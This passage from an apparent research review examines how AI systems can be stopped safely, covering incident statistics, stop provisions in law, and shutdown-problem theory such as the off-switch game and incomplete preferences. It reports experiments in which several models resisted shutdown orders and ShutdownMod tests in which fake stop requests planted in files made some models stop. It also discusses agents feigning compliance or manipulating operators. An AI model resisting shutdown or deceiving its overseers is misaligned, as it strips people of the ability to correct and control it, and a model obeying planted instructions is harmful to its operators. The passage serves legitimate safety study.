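Perez also examined 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded each case independently, and he resolved their disagreements under a procedure he had fixed in advance. He excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. A technical cutoff built into the system stopped it in only 32 of the other 241 cases, and companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest.

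The 80% figure can't be read as a failure rate for stop buttons, because a database of harms leaves out most of the occasions when someone stopped a system in time, and many of its entries involve things like deepfakes, for which a handoff would make little sense. The coding is also imperfect. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed and changed the coding of five.

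The physical harms are more relevant to handoffs. Perez identified 632 cases in which a stop would have been possible but nobody had provided for one. In most of them, the technical means existed but the legal or institutional authority to use them was missing. However, the technical means were missing in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm, and in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that acted over many steps with little supervision, most of which were vehicles or robots. Perez treats this breakdown as exploratory, and the numbers are small, but they suggest that giving someone the authority to stop such a system will often not be enough.

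### What the law leaves open

Perez surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping a system that is already running.

The EU AI Act's stop button must bring a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state", but the Act does not define that state or explain how to reach it. It also does not specify who may order the stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. No public authority has the power to press the button. For an AI agent, whether the state is safe would depend on which of the six interruptions people used and what they preserved at each step, and none of the 40 instruments addresses this.

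Some of this vagueness exists because the Act covers many kinds of product, and a safe state for a medical device may have nothing in common with one for a power grid. But older safety law handles the same variety by requiring each operator to work out the details. Under process-safety rules, a chemical plant's operator must identify its safety systems and show that they are adequate, while technical standards specify how reliable those systems must be. An emergency order can also leave time to stop safely. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

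Some American proposals address part of this problem. A California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models completely, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to preserve a model and its operating records when the government orders a stop. Neither sets out the order for shutting down the parts of a running system, which a chemical plant's operators would have in writing before starting the plant.

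## Whether the system lets itself be stopped

Even a system with a safe handoff procedure may have incentives to resist being stopped. Off-switch and corrigibility research addresses this problem, but most of it assumes that stopping does no harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, for example, can satisfy Carey and Everitt's caution condition by counting only harmless shutdown states as safe. That is reasonable in a study of incentives, but engineers still have to build a system that has such states.

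Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the four conditions that Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes

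A system that met the third condition might keep a handoff procedure working, but none of the four conditions requires a system to have one.

### The off-switch game

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies conditions under which a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine in the paper's model wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the machine off. Being off has a value of 0.

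Suppose the machine estimates that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If the machine waits, a rational human allows the action if it is good and vetoes it if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain of 3.2 is the expected harm that the veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The machine defers because the human's decision gives it information, so it would gain nothing from a switch that went off at random.

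The result depends heavily on a safe stop, which is easy to miss when "off" is set at 0. That setting is mathematically harmless, because only the differences between outcomes matter. If stopping in the invented example instead has a value of −5, the human still vetoes the bad action, since −5 is better than −8, but the expected value of waiting is now only 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. The last column below adds human error, assuming that she makes the wrong choice equally often for good and bad actions.

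| Cost of stopping | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once | Error rate at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 8 | 2.8 | 0 | 0% |

The less safe a stop is, therefore, the less human error the machine will tolerate, until it has no reason to defer. In the earlier grid example, the harm from stopping gave the operator a reason not to press the button, and here it also gives the system a reason to keep her from stopping it.

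### Mistaken humans, mistaken machines and private information

Human error matters even when stopping has no downside. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model, a machine that is certain what a human wants will defer to that human only if the human is perfectly rational.

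That certainty may be misplaced. If a programming error left the machine in the example 99% sure that the action was good, it would expect to gain only 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 by waiting. It would then defer only to someone it expected to be wrong less than 1% of the time. This is a serious problem for Direction 9, because the same mistake that leads developers to misjudge a system may also give it false beliefs about what they want. Ryan Carey (2018) examined a related weakness, the assumption that the human and the machine have exactly the same payoffs.

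The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its File Deletion Game, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

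| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The overall average is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and waits only with the newer code. That raises the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, but it means the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational user even though both want the same thing.

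The assistant could always defer to the user without loss if she knew everything it knew, or if it could tell her everything it had observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that partly closing this gap, by giving the user more information or the assistant less, sometimes makes the assistant defer less. A full briefing before a handoff could therefore make the assistant more likely to hand over control, but a brief summary might not.

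Another simplification is that the human can only approve the machine's action or switch the machine off. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let an overseer and an agent interact repeatedly, and the overseer can replace the agent's action with a different one. They tested this in a simulated grid with patches of lava, where the overseer knew nothing about the agent's task and chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask for help near lava and act alone elsewhere, and it completed its task without entering any lava. Correcting an agent can therefore avoid the losses that come from stopping it. In this model, however, the overseer can intervene only if the agent asks.

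### Agents that don't care when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more pessimistic result. Under his assumptions, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen then. An agent that discriminates well enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

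*The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay on Thornley's proposed solution, gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose an agent prefers a long run that makes $20 to a long run that makes $10, and its third option is to make $5 and shut down early. If the agent is indifferent between the early shutdown and the $10 run, it must prefer the $20 run to the early shutdown. If it is indifferent between the early shutdown and the $20 run, it must prefer the early shutdown to the $10 run. Either way, it has a preference about when it shuts down in at least one of these comparisons.

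This argument assumes that the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that it either prefers one of two options or finds them exactly equal. If it finds them equal, any improvement to one would make the agent prefer that one. People's preferences are often incomplete. In the essay's example, someone torn between careers as an accountant and a clown might remain torn after a small change in salary. Thornley proposes building agents whose preferences are incomplete in this way between any two courses of events in which shutdown comes at different times, but which have ordinary preferences when shutdown comes at the same time.

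Suppose an agent makes $1 in the first period if it leaves its shutdown button alone and nothing if it blocks the button. If it is still running in the second period, it makes another $2. An ordinary profit-maximizing agent would block the button if that raised its chance of reaching the second period by more than 50 percentage points. Thornley's agent instead compares $1 with $0 for an early shutdown, and $3 with $2 for a late one. It makes more by leaving the button alone in both comparisons, so it does that. This works only if interfering with the button always reduces the agent's earnings.

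Developers would train such agents by reducing the reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, which encourages the agent to choose a length at random. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) tried this in simulated grids where agents collected coins and could press a button to prolong the run. Thorstad reports that the agents learned to choose lengths almost at random and collected nearly the maximum number of coins for each length.

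Thorstad objects that this reduces performance. An ordinary agent learns to prolong the game from two steps to five if that lets it collect both coins instead of one, but the specially trained agent often doesn't. The loss can be arbitrarily large if enough coins are within reach. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins collected. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the goal is an agent that won't go out of its way to keep running.

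The loss is harder to accept when the extra time would be used for a safe handoff. An abrupt stop now and a staged handoff that takes ten minutes are runs of different lengths, so Thornley's agent would have no preference between them. The essay also scores a run by the total of what the agent achieved before shutdown, so the state it leaves behind doesn't count. Designers could perhaps treat the handoff as part of the shutdown and reward the agent for leaving a safe state.

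### Putting the stop command first

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead proposes making obedience to a stop command more important than anything else. It uses *lexical priority*, which works like alphabetical order. The system first compares its options by whether they follow the command and considers the task only to break ties. A large bonus for obeying is not enough, because the value of the remaining work can exceed it. If the bonus is worth 100 and each job is worth 30, a system gains by disobeying once it has four jobs left. An infinite bonus would make the differences between jobs negligible, so the system could not choose among them. The paper leaves how to build a system with lexical priority to future work.

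They also add the condition that the "surrounding infrastructure can handle the resulting transition to a safe state". Their example is an aircraft's autopilot, with a qualified pilot present to take over. Direction 9 is mostly about meeting this condition. Without it, strict priority would bring back the danger that one person's bad decision shuts down a city's grid, because no amount of harm could outweigh the command.

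### How much the theorems prove

Some researchers use results like Thornley's to argue that it would be hard to design a competent agent that people could stop before it caused an existential catastrophe. Thorstad replies that this argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that compete with staying on. The agent in Thornley's theorem also has not been asked to stop. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting he finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to stop also gives the agent evidence that continuing would be harmful, as in the off-switch game.

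Thornley argues that developers can't count on training to produce this kind of respect. They may miss some attempts to interfere with the button and so fail to penalize them. An agent may learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or it may pretend to have learned not to interfere. Thorstad grants that agents will not always do what people want, but thinks that is far from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

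Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training, and show that it will then probably avoid shutdown in certain unfamiliar settings. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible for today's models, since one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The objection is fair for models with broad knowledge, but the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had learned a badly mistaken goal despite performing well in training.

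Thorstad's criticism of the claim about existential catastrophe is persuasive, but the case for Direction 9 does not depend on that claim. A controller that ignored a stop order could do serious damage without threatening humanity. People who have misunderstood a system may also warn it late or without much confidence, and a system with information they lack may have reason to discount the warning.

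### What happens when people ask models to stop

Thorstad summarizes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow the shutdown, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

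Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear or conflicting instructions. But Benavoli and colleagues note that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Developers normally intend the system prompt to take precedence, so these models had apparently not learned the order of priority that a reliable stop command would need.

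In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents doing software tasks and observed what the model did next. They tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

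These rates are low, but they varied between settings. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, although the two benchmarks also used different interfaces and scoring rules. The experiment did not cover attempts to prevent a request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score.

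In the main tests, models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without this check, including some with fake requests planted in files and query results, which the models should have ignored. The published non-compliance rates exaggerate the effect of the check, because only the runs without it count replies that neither stopped nor continued the work as failures. The share of requests that led the model to stop is a fairer comparison. These are the results for Terminal-Bench:

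| Model | Stopped, check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped for a planted request, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |

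Six of the seven models stopped more often when the check was available. DeepSeek stopped less often, partly because 20% of its replies neither stopped nor continued the work. Without the check, the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably also tended to obey planted ones, though DeepSeek was again an exception. If such a model ran a power grid, anyone who could slip text into its data could shut the model down. A signature check is the obvious remedy, but Biyani and colleagues did not test it against the planted requests.

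### When a system should ask for more time

The models could also choose to postpone the shutdown, which ShutdownMod scores as non-compliance. On SWE-chat, postponements made up slightly more than half of the non-compliant responses. In some of these responses, the model accepted the order and asked for no extra time, but still chose the postponement option.

This scoring makes sense when the order is to stop at once and stopping does little harm. But a safe handoff may need a delay. An agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database might have to finish or undo the move before anyone could safely take over. If it stopped immediately, it would pass the test but leave the records in a mess.

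To distinguish a justified delay from stalling, a test would have to measure the harm an immediate stop would do. Testers could make the same stop request at two points in a task, one where stopping is harmless and one where it would do harm. A good system would request a delay only at the second. ShutdownMod ends too soon to show what happens after such a request, so testers would also need to follow the system through the delay. They would check that it did only the work the handover required, stopped at the time it had given, and stopped at once if the operator insisted. Finally, they could have one person take over from the state the system left after the delay and another from the state an immediate stop would have left, since the delay was worth granting only if the first person did better.
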